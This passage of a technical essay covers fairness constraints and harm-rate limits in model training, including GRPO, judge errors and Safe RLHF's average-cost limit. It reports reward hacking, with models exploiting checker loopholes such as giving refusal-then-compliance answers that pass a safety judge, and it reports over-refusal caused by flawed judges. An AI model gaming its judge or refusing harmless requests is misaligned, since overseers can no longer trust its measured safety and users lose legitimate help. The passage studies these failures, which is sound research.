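Whenever $L$ falls below the chosen level $b$, gradient descent pushes it back up, so some training errors always remain for MinDiff to act on.

To compare the results, they gave men and women separate thresholds that kept the gap within 10 points, then measured the error. For the widest CelebA network, the error was 5.8% without MinDiff, 6.1% with MinDiff alone, and 4.7% with MinDiff plus either early stopping or flooding. But the CelebA error was 6.8% when the stopping rule used the combined loss, which includes the MinDiff term. On Waterbirds, flooding helped little, while early stopping and weight decay worked well. The comparison lacks networks with regularisation but no MinDiff, so it is unclear how much the fairness penalty contributed.

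Chen, Wang and Kolar (2020) offer some theoretical reassurance about width. In *Provably Training Overparameterized Neural Network Classifiers with Non-convex Constraints*, they prove that sufficiently wide two-layer networks can come close to satisfying such constraints. But their training method keeps the weights within a fixed distance of their starting values, which is itself a form of regularisation.

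A second remedy is to retrain only the last layer. In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) trained a network without a fairness penalty, then froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer. They used the CelebA hair task and measured the equalised-odds gap, which is the larger of the differences in true positive and false positive rates. The table gives averages over 20 runs, in percentage points.

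| What they trained | Training gap | Test gap |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with penalty | 0.0 | 49.9 |
| Last layer, no penalty | 30.8 | 32.7 |
| Last layer, balanced data | 10.0 | 20.7 |
| Last layer, with penalty | 17.7 | 15.3 |
| Last layer, balanced data and penalty | 3.1 | 10.7 |

"Balanced data" means equal numbers of photographs for each combination of sex and hair colour. The best method reduced accuracy from 91.4% to 89.2%. Its test gap is imprecise because the test set contains only 180 blond men, so each one shifts their miss rate by more than half a point. But the improvement from 49.9 to 10.7 is far too large to be noise.

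Mao and colleagues attribute the success to the last layer's small number of parameters, which makes overfitting harder. Their further tests complicate this explanation, because retraining almost any other block of layers with balanced data and a penalty also worked. Balancing the data probably matters a great deal. On a second task, judging age from photographs, the penalty alone reduced the gap only from 15.2 to 14.0 points, while balanced data alone reduced it to 10.4 and the two together reduced it to 2.6.

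Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, examined the role of balance more directly, without a fairness penalty. Earlier researchers had found that retraining the last layer on held-out data improved accuracy for the worst-served group, even when the held-out data seemed as unbalanced as the training data. Hill and colleagues tested whether this was because the network had not yet fitted the held-out examples, but found no support for this explanation. Retraining helped greatly when the held-out set had better group balance than the training set, but did not help when the balance was the same. Two methods that appeared to work without group labels were indirectly balancing the groups.

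Laakom and colleagues instead balanced the groups within each training batch. With 2,500 training examples from COMPAS, this reduced the test gap between men and women from 2.6 to 0.3 points for one method and from 9.8 to 0.8 for another, but only from 13.6 to 12.6 for a third. The smallest figures cannot be ordinary gaps in acceptance rates, because sampling noise alone would produce a larger gap on average. If the classifier accepted half of each group, that gap would be about 1 point even with all of the roughly 6,100 people in COMPAS as test cases. The figures probably compare average scores, which vary less than yes-or-no decisions, so they do not show that the decisions became equally fair.

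Another approach builds fairness into the earlier layers. *Deep Fair Learning* (2025) trained such a network, then replaced its final classifier with a new one trained with no fairness term. On tabular and text data, the replacement changed the gap in true positive rates by at most 0.51 points. Cherepanova and colleagues had less success when they removed information about sex from face features. The accuracy gap between men and women grew from 4.6 to 8.4 points when they altered women's features. It shrank to 1.8 points when they altered men's, mainly because accuracy for men fell.

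### Setting the multiplier on held-out data

A model can look fairer on its training data than it is, so separate data can be used to set how strongly the constraint is enforced. *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (Cotter, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) adapts the proxy-Lagrangian to do this. It trains the model on one half of the data and sets the multipliers by counting the model's decisions on the other half. Suppose the limit on the acceptance gap is 5 points, and the gap is 1 point on the first half and 8 on the second. The multiplier rises because the gap on the second half exceeds the limit, whereas it would have fallen if it were based on the first half.

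The held-out data influence the model only through the multipliers, one number per constraint, so the model can't overfit them much. One version of the method has a guarantee that does not depend on the model's size. With two limits on overall rates and 10,000 held-out people, the population rates are within roughly 3 percentage points of the held-out rates, with 95% probability. That version again requires a nearly perfect optimiser, so the experiments used a simpler version without a guarantee.

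Each cell below gives the test error in per cent, followed by the worst violation of any constraint in percentage points, averaged over 100 runs.

| Task | No constraint | All data for both purposes | Separate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 14.2; 30.0 | 17.3; 2.2 | 19.9; none |
| Business listings | 15.6; 27.8 | 22.2; 7.3 | 22.1; 7.2 |
| Adult | 15.6; 7.5 | 15.6; 1.1 | 16.9; 0.5 |
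| COMPAS | 35.3; 4.6 | 35.3; 3.8 | 37.8; 0.4 |

On COMPAS, an unconstrained neural network violated the constraint by only 0.4 points on the training data but 4.6 on the test data, so enforcing the constraint on the training data had almost no effect. Using separate halves of the data to fit the model and enforce the constraint nearly eliminated the violation. The network misclassified 22% of its training examples, so training data can be misleading even when a model doesn't fit every label.

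Splitting the data raised error by 1 to 3 points on three tasks. Some of this increase probably comes from training the parameters on half as much data rather than from the stricter constraint. The split made no difference for business listings. The 16 countries in that task averaged at most about 360 held-out examples each, so the held-out counts were noisy.

Cherepanova and colleagues also used held-out data, but they computed the fairness penalty's gradient on it and used that gradient to update the network. The test gap in the X-ray experiment did not improve. They suggest that the network overfitted the held-out set, which is possible because the gradient can change every parameter, whereas a multiplier changes only the strength of the penalty. But increasing a multiplier has no effect if the network fits its training data so well that the surrogate's gradient is zero.

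### Building in a margin

Even a model that does not overfit often violates its constraint on new data. When a limit on a fairness gap reduces accuracy, the most accurate model allowed usually has a gap exactly at the limit on the training data. Its true gap is then about as likely to be above the limit as below it. Xue, Sun and Yurochkin (2023), in *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees*, prove that, for large samples and under standard conditions, a model trained with the plain constraint violates the true one about half the time.

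The obvious correction is a stricter limit in training. Let $g_i(\theta)$ be person $i$'s contribution to the constraint, so that the constraint holds when the average of these contributions is at most zero. Adding a margin gives

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i(\theta)+z\,\frac{\hat\sigma(\theta)}{\sqrt n}\le0$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the contributions and $z$ sets the probability of meeting the true constraint. For 95%, $z$ is 1.645. In the example with 500 people per group, the margin is 4.8 percentage points, so a limit of 5 points in the population requires a gap of just 0.2 points in training. With 5,000 people per group, 3.5 points would be enough.

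This formula is awkward to train on because the margin changes with the model and can make a convex constraint non-convex. Xue and colleagues instead require the constraint to hold for every slight reweighting of the training data. The worst reweighting gives more weight to the people who contribute most to the violation, which raises the average by about the same margin. The amount of reweighting allowed depends only on $z$ and $n$, so the engineer does not have to estimate $\hat\sigma$. For rates, they again use the count to set the multiplier and a surrogate to train the model.

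One experiment tested whether a constraint met in training holds on new data, using logistic regression on the Adult data with demographic-parity limits between 1 and 5 percentage points. Over 100 repetitions, the plain constraint held on test data about half the time. When the target probability of meeting the limit was set to 60%, 75%, 90% or 95%, the observed frequencies matched. Moving from the plain constraint to the 95% target raised the error by about 2 percentage points.

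The 95% applies to each constraint separately. Unless the engineer widens the margins, two independent constraints would both hold about 90% of the time, and twenty would all hold about 36% of the time. The theory also assumes a smooth constraint and a single best solution. A network large enough to fit every label usually has many equally good solutions, so the guarantee does not cover it.

The probability describes the training procedure, meaning that about 95 of 100 training sets would produce a classifier within the limit. To check a particular classifier, an engineer still needs fresh data and a margin of error, as in the high-confidence tests that some developers apply to language models' harm scores.

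## Does a language model that samples its answers need a surrogate at all?

A loan classifier's acceptance rate changes in jumps as its parameters change, because the parameters fix every decision. A chatbot normally draws its answer at random, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its parameters set the probabilities. If a small parameter change lowers the probability of a harmful answer from 3.0% to 2.9%, the expected harm rate falls by the same amount. The rate therefore has a slope, and training can estimate that slope from yes-or-no labels.

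### The gradient of a rate

Let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives answer $y$ to some prompt, and let $u(y)$ be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\nabla_\theta\,P(\text{harm})&=\nabla_\theta\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,u(y)\\&=\sum_y u(y)\,\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\\&=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\bigl[u(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\bigr]\end{aligned}$$

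The second line uses the identity $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$. The indicator $u$ does not depend on $\theta$, so we don't need to differentiate it. We can estimate the gradient by sampling answers, labeling each one 0 or 1, and averaging the expression in the last line. Statisticians call $\nabla\log\pi$ the score function, so this is called the score-function gradient. In reinforcement learning it is known as REINFORCE.

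We can check this with a model that has a single parameter $z$ and refuses with probability $p=\sigma(z)$, where $u$ is 1 for a refusal and 0 for any other answer. A refusal contributes $1-p$ to the average and any other answer contributes 0, so the expected value is $p(1-p)$, the slope of the sigmoid. The sigmoid here is the model's true refusal probability, not a surrogate for it.

The same labels can also set a multiplier, because their average estimates the rate. If a graded harm score replaces $u$, the formula gives the gradient of the average score. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar estimator to constrain the whole distribution of scores.

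The result holds only for the sampling method used in training. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) trained chatbots on random samples but tested them with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. Under greedy decoding, the answer is again a fixed function of the parameters, so the rate stays constant over small parameter changes except at the points where it jumps.

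### Rare harm gives little signal

Many developers use a group-relative method such as GRPO. It samples several answers to each prompt, gives each one a reward $r_i$, and replaces $u$ in the formula with the advantage

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

If all the answers in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect on training. Suppose the reward is 1 for a safe answer and 0 for a harmful one, 1% of answers are harmful, and each group has eight answers. The probability that a group contains both kinds is

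$$1-0.99^8-0.01^8\approx 7.7\%$$

More than nine tenths of the groups therefore provide no training signal. For an average harm rate of 1%, this is the best case, because it assumes harm is spread evenly across prompts, and harm usually clusters on certain prompts. If the model gives harmful answers half the time on 2% of prompts and never on the rest, only 2% of groups contain both harmful and harmless answers. With 64 answers per prompt, up to 47% of groups would be mixed, but the model would have to generate eight times as many answers.

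Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how fast the share $p$ of bad answers falls under GRPO when the labels are perfect:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,p^{3/2}(1-p)^{3/2}$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate. For small $p$, reducing the rate of harmful answers to 0.1% takes about three times as long as reducing it to 1%. The formula probably overestimates the speed of training for small groups. At a 1% rate, it puts safe answers ten standard deviations above harmful ones, but in a group of eight with one harmful answer the gap is only about three, so the push away from harmful answers is weaker.

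One response is to choose prompts that give a signal. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a training run in which the developers sampled eight answers to each prompt and discarded the prompts whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. This saves computation, but the harm rate on the remaining prompts no longer estimates the rate that users will see. A developer who wants to cap that rate has to measure it on a separate, unfiltered set.

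The other response is to smooth the reward. Lee and colleagues used Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability $p_{\text{harm}}$ that an answer is harmful. They compared a reward of $1-p_{\text{harm}}$ with a 0/1 reward that was 1 if $p_{\text{harm}}$ was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and a group of eight answers per prompt. For harmful prompts, 92% of the groups gave no signal with the 0/1 reward, compared with 70–75% with the probability-based reward.

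Training on a judge's probability of harm brings back a surrogate, since it lowers an average probability instead of the number of harmful answers. GRPO makes this matter more because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores in each group. If a judge rates eight safe answers between 1% and 3% harmful, that standard deviation is tiny, so the differences between them affect training about as much as the difference between a safe answer and a dangerous one would in another group. Some of the extra training signal may therefore reflect tone or topic instead of harm.

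Still, the smooth reward did at least as well in this experiment. Before training, the model complied with 28.7% of the requests in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. After training, it complied with 4.0% and 15.3% in the two runs that used the probability as the reward, and with 16.3% and 16.7% in the two that used the 0/1 reward. There were only two runs per reward, and the results fluctuated a lot during training. The run that ended at 15.3% had been at 1.3% a hundred steps earlier.

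### The judge becomes the stand-in

The derivation assumed that $u$ is correct. In practice, a judge, usually another language model, supplies $u$, and training lowers the share of answers the judge flags. The surrogate gap is now the difference between this share and the true harm rate.

Suppose a judge misses 5% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If 0.5% of a chatbot's answers are harmful, the judge flags

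$$0.95\times0.5\%+0.02\times99.5\%\approx2.5\%$$

Only about a fifth of the flagged answers are harmful. The chatbot already meets a limit of 1% harmful answers, but it is far over a cap of 1% on flagged answers. Even if it stopped giving harmful answers, the judge would still flag 2% of its answers. To get down to 1%, it has to give fewer of the harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags, such as those about medicines, weapons in history or computer security.

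One can correct the cap for the judge's errors. If a share $t$ of answers is harmful, the judge flags a share $0.02+0.93\,t$, so a 1% limit on harmful answers becomes a 2.93% limit on flagged answers. This works only while the judge's error rates stay the same. If training halves the false alarm rate to 1%, a flag rate of 2.93% could mean that 2% of answers are harmful.

Training a model against a judge can change these error rates. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) calls an error random if it depends only on whether the answer is really good or bad, and systematic if it depends on another property of the answer, such as a keyword. A model can learn to trigger or avoid a systematic error but not a random one. If the false alarms in the example were random, the model could never meet the cap, and a multiplier would keep growing.

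Random errors are otherwise fairly harmless. Rad and colleagues show that, with such errors, the direction of learning depends only on the share of good answers the judge passes minus the share of bad answers it passes. In the example, this is 98% minus 5%, or 93 percentage points. As long as the difference is positive, the model's share of bad answers falls towards zero, though more slowly than it would without errors. Their experiments on programming tasks with artificially corrupted rewards were consistent with this.

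Real judges make systematic errors, and over-refusal is one sign of them. Lee and colleagues trained a second model, Qwen2.5-7B, on Jev's probabilities, with a reward that penalised refusals of harmless prompts. Its refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look risky, still rose from 17.9% to 47.8% in one run and 76.9% in the other. On Llama, however, the rate fell.

A weaker judge seems to make over-refusal worse. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, graded answers with OpenAI models of four sizes, which were 44% to 94% accurate on hand-labelled examples. With smaller graders, the trained chatbot was about equally safe but refused more harmless requests. Over-refusal can also arise without a judge's mistakes. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, found that models trained to refuse harmful requests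 also refused most versions of those requests with the harmful part removed.

### When the model learns the judge's mistakes

A checker can also make the opposite error and miss harm, which the model can then learn to produce. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied both kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, using arithmetic problems where they knew the right answers and could build faults into the checker.

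When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models learned to use the word and stopped improving too early. When the word was "python", they began to write code with invented output, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. Wrong rejections did less damage. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning, because one model switched to Chinese.

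I doubt this last result carries over to safety, where a wrong rejection means the judge has flagged a harmless answer. A model that avoids such answers is over-refusing.

The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome either. One checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, whether above or below it. Making it accept only errors in one direction reduced its initial error rate but led to worse results, presumably because the models learned to overestimate or underestimate systematically. Using a perfect checker at every tenth step repaired most of the damage when learning had stalled, but preventing a collapse required one at every second step.

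A model also has to find a loophole by chance before it can learn to exploit it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) also used mathematics problems, with a judge rigged to accept every answer that lacked the required box. One model began to exploit this after about 300 accepted samples. Another, which the researchers had not prepared to give such answers, produced only five in 76,800 attempts and never learned to exploit the loophole.

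Lee and colleagues looked for the same behaviour with safety judges. Before training, Jev confidently passed 11.2% (30 of 267) of the answers that people had labelled harmful. They tracked how often this happened during training, using two other models, Qwen3Guard and gpt-oss, as reference judges that did not affect the reward. The table gives the percentage of answers to harmful prompts that a reference judge rated harmful but the training judge confidently passed. The first figure covers the first 50 steps, and the second covers the second half of training.

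| Training judge and reward | Run | According to Qwen3Guard | According to gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, probability | 1 | 1.48 → 0.54 | 0.70 → 0.44 |
| Jev, probability | 2 | 1.74 → 1.30 | 1.12 → 0.72 |
| Jev, 0/1 | 1 | 2.41 → 3.93 | 1.42 → 1.98 |
| Jev, 0/1 | 2 | 2.00 → 3.74 | 1.49 → 2.16 |
| WildGuard, probability | 1 | 0.27 → 0.21 | 0.95 → 2.01 |
| WildGuard, probability | 2 | 0.16 → 0.21 | 1.18 → 1.54 |

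Missed harm fell when the reward was Jev's probability and rose when the reward was 0/1, although the judge was the same. This is possibly because the 0/1 reward gives the same score to an answer rated 40% harmful as to one rated 1%, so nothing pushes the model further from the boundary.

The WildGuard runs look most like exploitation. Most of the additional answers that gpt-oss flagged began with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of these 310 answers unsafe.

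The reference judges behind all these figures also make mistakes. Two people checked 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, taken from separate Jev runs with the probability reward. Only 13% were labelled harmful in the end, and the two people often disagreed. The true levels of missed harm are therefore probably much lower than the table suggests, and nobody has checked by hand whether they really rose under the 0/1 reward or WildGuard.

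Adding more judges has limited benefit because judges tend to miss the same answers. Llama Guard 3, another safety classifier, also missed 15 of the 30 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed. If their errors were independent, it would have missed about 3. In the human check, people labelled as harmful ten answers that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 caught only one of them.

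### Joining safety and helpfulness

A model can satisfy even a perfect safety judge by refusing everything. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a 4-billion-parameter chatbot trained only to pass a safety judge. WildGuard classified its responses to all the test prompts as safe, but the chatbot's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Developers therefore reward helpfulness as well as safety.

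Mu and colleagues used a reward model to score how helpful an answer was, and a grader to estimate the probability that statements such as "the response contains judgmental language" were true of it. The total reward was the helpfulness score plus a weighted sum of these probabilities. They wanted the total to rank good answers above bad ones, but the number of wrongly ranked pairs is a count, so they fitted the weights with a hinge loss instead.

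Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe the product that OpenAI used for GPT-5:

$$r=h\cdot s$$

Both factors lie between 0 and 1. The safety score $s$ is 1 for an answer that complies with the policy, 0 for a severe violation, and in between for a mild one. The helpfulness score $h$ is high if the answer does what the user asked or offers useful alternatives. Without credit for alternatives, a refusal would have $h=0$ and earn no more than a dangerous answer.

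A hard gate uses the helpfulness score only if the answer passes a safety test. With $H$ for helpfulness, the second chatbot in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* received

$$r=\begin{cases}\min(-10,H)&\text{if unsafe}\\ \min(-5,H)&\text{if a refusal}\\ H&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This penalises every refusal, even of a harmful request, so the model does best if it finds a safe and useful reply.

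To compare the three designs, suppose a user asks how thieves break into cars. The sum in the table weights safety at 0.5, and the gate returns $h$ if $s$ is at least 0.9 and −1 otherwise.

| Answer | h | s | Sum | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | −1 |
| Overview with one risky detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | **1.3** | **0.72** | −1 |
| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.60 | **0.6** |
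| Refusal with alternatives | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.3 |

Only the gate ranks the general overview first. The sum ranks full instructions above a refusal. A safety weight above 0.7 would reverse this, and one above 1.5 would make the general overview the best answer, but other requests would need different weights. The product gives full instructions a score of zero, however helpful they are, but it can still rank an answer with a mild violation above a less helpful one without any.

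The gate is also the most sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly lowers the general overview's safety score to 0.8, the overview's reward under the gate drops from 0.6 to −1, and refusing becomes the best choice. Under the product, the reward drops only to 0.48, which is still higher than the reward for refusing. None of the three includes a limit on the harm rate, such as 1%, so the resulting rate depends on the weights, scales and thresholds, as it does with any fixed penalty.

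The gate worked well for the Qwen chatbot, but how well depends on which model judges the answers. The refusal rate was 5.3%, and WildGuard rated 98.1% of the answers safe, up from 64.7% before training. A larger Qwen model rated only 86.5% of the same answers safe.

In Mu and colleagues' human evaluation, the chatbot trained with the sum avoided disallowed content in 97.3% of cases and answered 97.0% of harmless requests. The chatbot trained on human safety labels avoided disallowed content in 100% of cases but answered 84.7% of harmless requests. Only 70 of the 353 test prompts should have been refused, so the evidence on over-refusal is stronger than the evidence on safety.

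Yuan and colleagues compared safe completions with refusal training on two otherwise identical models, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The model trained with safe completions was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on others. In a separate test, human reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the product, because the safe-completion method also changed the example answers used earlier in training.

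Its remaining failures were milder, and reviewers rated a third fewer answers clearly unsafe. But unsafe answers became slightly more common on openly malicious requests about illegal activity. Yuan and colleagues think the additional unsafe answers were probably less severe. A product reward could well have this effect because it lets helpfulness make up for a mild violation, whereas a cap on the share of harmful answers counts mild and severe violations equally.

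## Does a low average harm score mean that harmful answers are rare?

Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train a language model to give answers that people prefer. Rewards that combine helpfulness and safety set no limit on harm. Safe RLHF, a widely adopted variant of RLHF, limits the average harm score of the answers, but not the share that are harmful. A model can meet this limit and still give harmful answers often, because very safe answers bring the average down.

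### How Safe RLHF limits harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and harm separately. The workers labelled an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They then compared pairs of answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons. They trained a cost model, which gives each answer $y$ a harm score $C(y)$, on the harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels. If $y_1$ is the more harmful answer of a pair, the cost model's loss is

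$$-\log\sigma\bigl(C(y_1)-C(y_2)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(s_1C(y_1)\bigr)-\log\sigma\bigl(s_2C(y_2)\bigr)$$

where $s$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The first term pushes the more harmful answer's score above the other's. The other two push unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it, so zero becomes the boundary.

The goal was a chatbot whose every answer scores zero or less. Dai and colleagues considered this difficult to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they replaced it with an expected-cost constraint, a limit on the average score over prompts and answers:

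$$\mathbb{E}\,[C(y)]+d\le 0$$

"Safe RLHF" limits the average harm score instead of the score of every answer. It requires the average plus an adjustable margin $d$ to be at most zero, and calls the result a "surrogate objective". A Lagrange multiplier enforces this limit. After three rounds of this training, human evaluators found the chatbot Alpaca-7B more helpful and less harmful.

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the method to multimodal models, which process more than text. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades reward against cost as the model generates an answer.

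### How safe answers offset unsafe ones

Suppose a model answers two prompts, and the answers get harm scores of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give this example in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* and call the effect safety compensation.

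The average harm score has the same weakness as the linear surrogate, since scores far from zero dominate it. The last two terms of the cost model's loss are ordinary logistic losses, so $\sigma(C)$ roughly estimates the probability that a person would label the answer unsafe. Lowering a score from 5 to 0 changes the average as much as lowering one from −5 to −10, but the first reduces that probability from 99% to 50%, while the second reduces it from 0.7% to 0.005%, which hardly matters.

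If every safe answer scored −10 and every unsafe one scored 5, two thirds of the answers could be unsafe before the average rose above zero. A stricter limit helps, but it gives a guarantee only if the scores have a known minimum. If no score can fall below $-M$, an average of $-m$ means that the unsafe share is at most

$$1-\frac{m}{M}$$

If the lowest possible score is −20, an average of −12.5 allows up to 37.5% of answers to be unsafe. To guarantee that at most 1% are unsafe, the average would have to be −19.8 or lower, so nearly every answer would have to score close to −20. A limit on the average can also be too strict. If 99 answers score −0.1 and one scores 20, the model fails a limit of zero on the average even though only 1% of its answers are unsafe.

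The multiplier responds to the average too. *Safe RLHF-V* gives the update

$$\ln\lambda_{k+1}=\ln\lambda_k+\alpha\,\lambda_k\,J_C$$

where $J_C$ is a moving average of the cost. With $\lambda=1$, a step size $\alpha$ of 0.1 and an average of −2.5, the multiplier falls to 0.78. Training thus puts less weight on safety while half the answers are unsafe.

Peng and colleagues tested this by choosing training prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the average limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. They trained it further with Safe RLHF and with their own method, RePO, running each five times. By the end, about a third of the answers in each batch of 128 were still unsafe with Safe RLHF, but only a few were with RePO. Because the researchers picked the prompts to create this situation, the experiment shows that safe answers can offset unsafe ones in the average, but not how often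 this happens.

### Clipping before or after averaging

RePO sets negative scores to zero before it averages them. Its objective is

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}[R(y)]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,C(y))\bigr]$$

where $R$ is the reward for helpfulness. (Like the other methods here, it also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point.) For the scores −10 and 5, the clipped average is $(0+5)/2=2.5$, so the penalty stays active. The clipped average is zero only if no answer scores above zero, which makes it equivalent to the original goal.

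The algorithm splits each batch into safe and unsafe answers. It trains on helpfulness alone for the safe ones, and on helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times the harm score for the unsafe ones. The penalty weight $\lambda$ rises by an amount proportional to the clipped average and never falls.

The table gives results on test prompts. The cost model and GPT-4o judged partly different prompts. SACPO, another method that limits the average, trains directly on pairs of answers, first for helpfulness and then for safety.

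| Model | Training | Average harm score | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% | −0.19 |
| | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Before | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
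| | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
| | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% | +2.90 |
| | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model's average harm score was almost 7 points below the limit, yet the cost model that produced those scores classified 23% of its answers as unsafe. RePO reduced this share to 8.5%.

RePO also lowered the average harm score further, so a stricter limit on the average might have achieved some of the same improvement. On Llama, RePO and Safe RLHF differed in more than clipping, although Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of clipping alone. RePO's learning rate was two and a half times as high, and its helpfulness objective was scaled by 0.05, a step they do not list for Safe RLHF. On Alpaca, they used a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had released.

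A small clipped average does not guarantee a small share of unsafe answers either. If half the answers score 0.02 and the rest are safe, the clipped average is only 0.01. This can happen because $\max(0,C)$ is below the unsafe-answer indicator for scores between 0 and 1, so it isn't an upper bound on it. The hinge $\max(0,1+C)$ is an upper bound, but it also penalises safe answers with scores between −1 and 0.

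Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, apply the same clipping function after averaging. With a limit $d$ on the average cost, they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[R(y)]-\lambda\,\max\bigl(0,\;\mathbb{E}[C(y)]-d\bigr)$$

For scores of −10 and 5 and a limit of zero, clipping after averaging gives a penalty of $\max(0,-2.5)=0$, so the low score still offsets the high one. Clipping the average only removes the reward for pushing it below the limit.

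Pandit and colleagues deliberately chose not to enforce safety on every answer, arguing that this would mean optimising the worst violation, which makes training brittle. RePO avoids this problem by averaging the violations instead of taking the largest.

Their own cost model also limits compensation by passing its output through a sigmoid, so that every score lies between 0 and 1. Scores of −10 and 5 become 0.00005 and 0.993, and their average of 0.497 would exceed a limit of 0.1. If the average is at most $d$, the share of answers with a score of at least 0.5 is at most $2d$. Guaranteeing that this share is at most 1% therefore requires an average of at most 0.005.

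The word "certifiable" refers to a theorem about the fixed weight $\lambda$. According to the theorem, if rewards lie between $-R_{\max}$ and $R_{\max}$, a weight of $R_{\max}/\epsilon$ keeps the average cost at the optimum within $\epsilon$ of the limit. In fact, the weight needs to be twice as large. Suppose one answer has reward 1 and cost 0.1, another has reward −1 and cost 0, and the limit is 0. For $\epsilon=0.06$, the theorem's weight is 16.7. Reward minus weighted cost is then higher for the first answer (−0.67 against −1), although its cost exceeds the limit by 0.1, which is more than $\epsilon$. In their experiments, Pandit and colleagues chose a moderate weight by trial, without using $R_{\max}$, so the guarantee did not apply to the trained model in any case.

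### What the cost model reacts to

All these methods depend on the harm score. Pandit and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model gave high harm scores to harmless answers that contained alarming words. In one example, a novelist asked how a character might pick a lock, and the chatbot replied that this takes a lockpick and suggested calling a locksmith. The cost model scored this answer 0.80, on the unsafe side. It gave 0.70 to an answer that told the user not to attempt social engineering because it is dangerous and unethical. The researchers' own cost model scored the two answers 0.05 and 0.35, both safe.

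They then collected a Safe RLHF chatbot's answers to 1,000 prompts. Safe RLHF's older cost model rated 94 of the answers safe, and human experts agreed on 86. The new cost model rated 786 safe, and the experts agreed on 714. The older model therefore flagged as unsafe at least 628 answers that the experts considered safe. On XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmful requests with harmless ones that sound alarming, the older model scored 0.07 and the new one 0.91.

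These results are hard to reconcile with those of Peng and colleagues, who found that the published Safe RLHF cost model rated 90.6% of the published chatbot's answers safe, not 9.4%. The prompts differed, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap. The two teams may also have run the cost model differently or used different thresholds.

Pandit and colleagues also blame the training data. They argue that comparisons can outweigh safety labels and push a safe answer's score above zero, because five answers to a prompt give ten possible comparisons but only five labels. But in the loss that Dai and colleagues published, every comparison comes with two label terms. When a safe answer's score is zero, its label pushes the score down with a force of 0.5, and a comparison with a safer answer that scores below zero pushes it up with a force of less than 0.5. The comparisons alone therefore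 cannot make a safe answer's best score positive.

On 1,172 prompts, human judges found the complete method's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 677 cases and more harmful in 455. The method differs from Safe RLHF in both its cost model and its objective, so the comparison doesn't show how much the clipping contributed.

### Testing the average on held-out prompts

A measured average can also be too low by chance. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, guard against this with a method called HC-RLHF. After training, they measure the harm scores of the model's answers to $m$ held-out prompts and release the model only if

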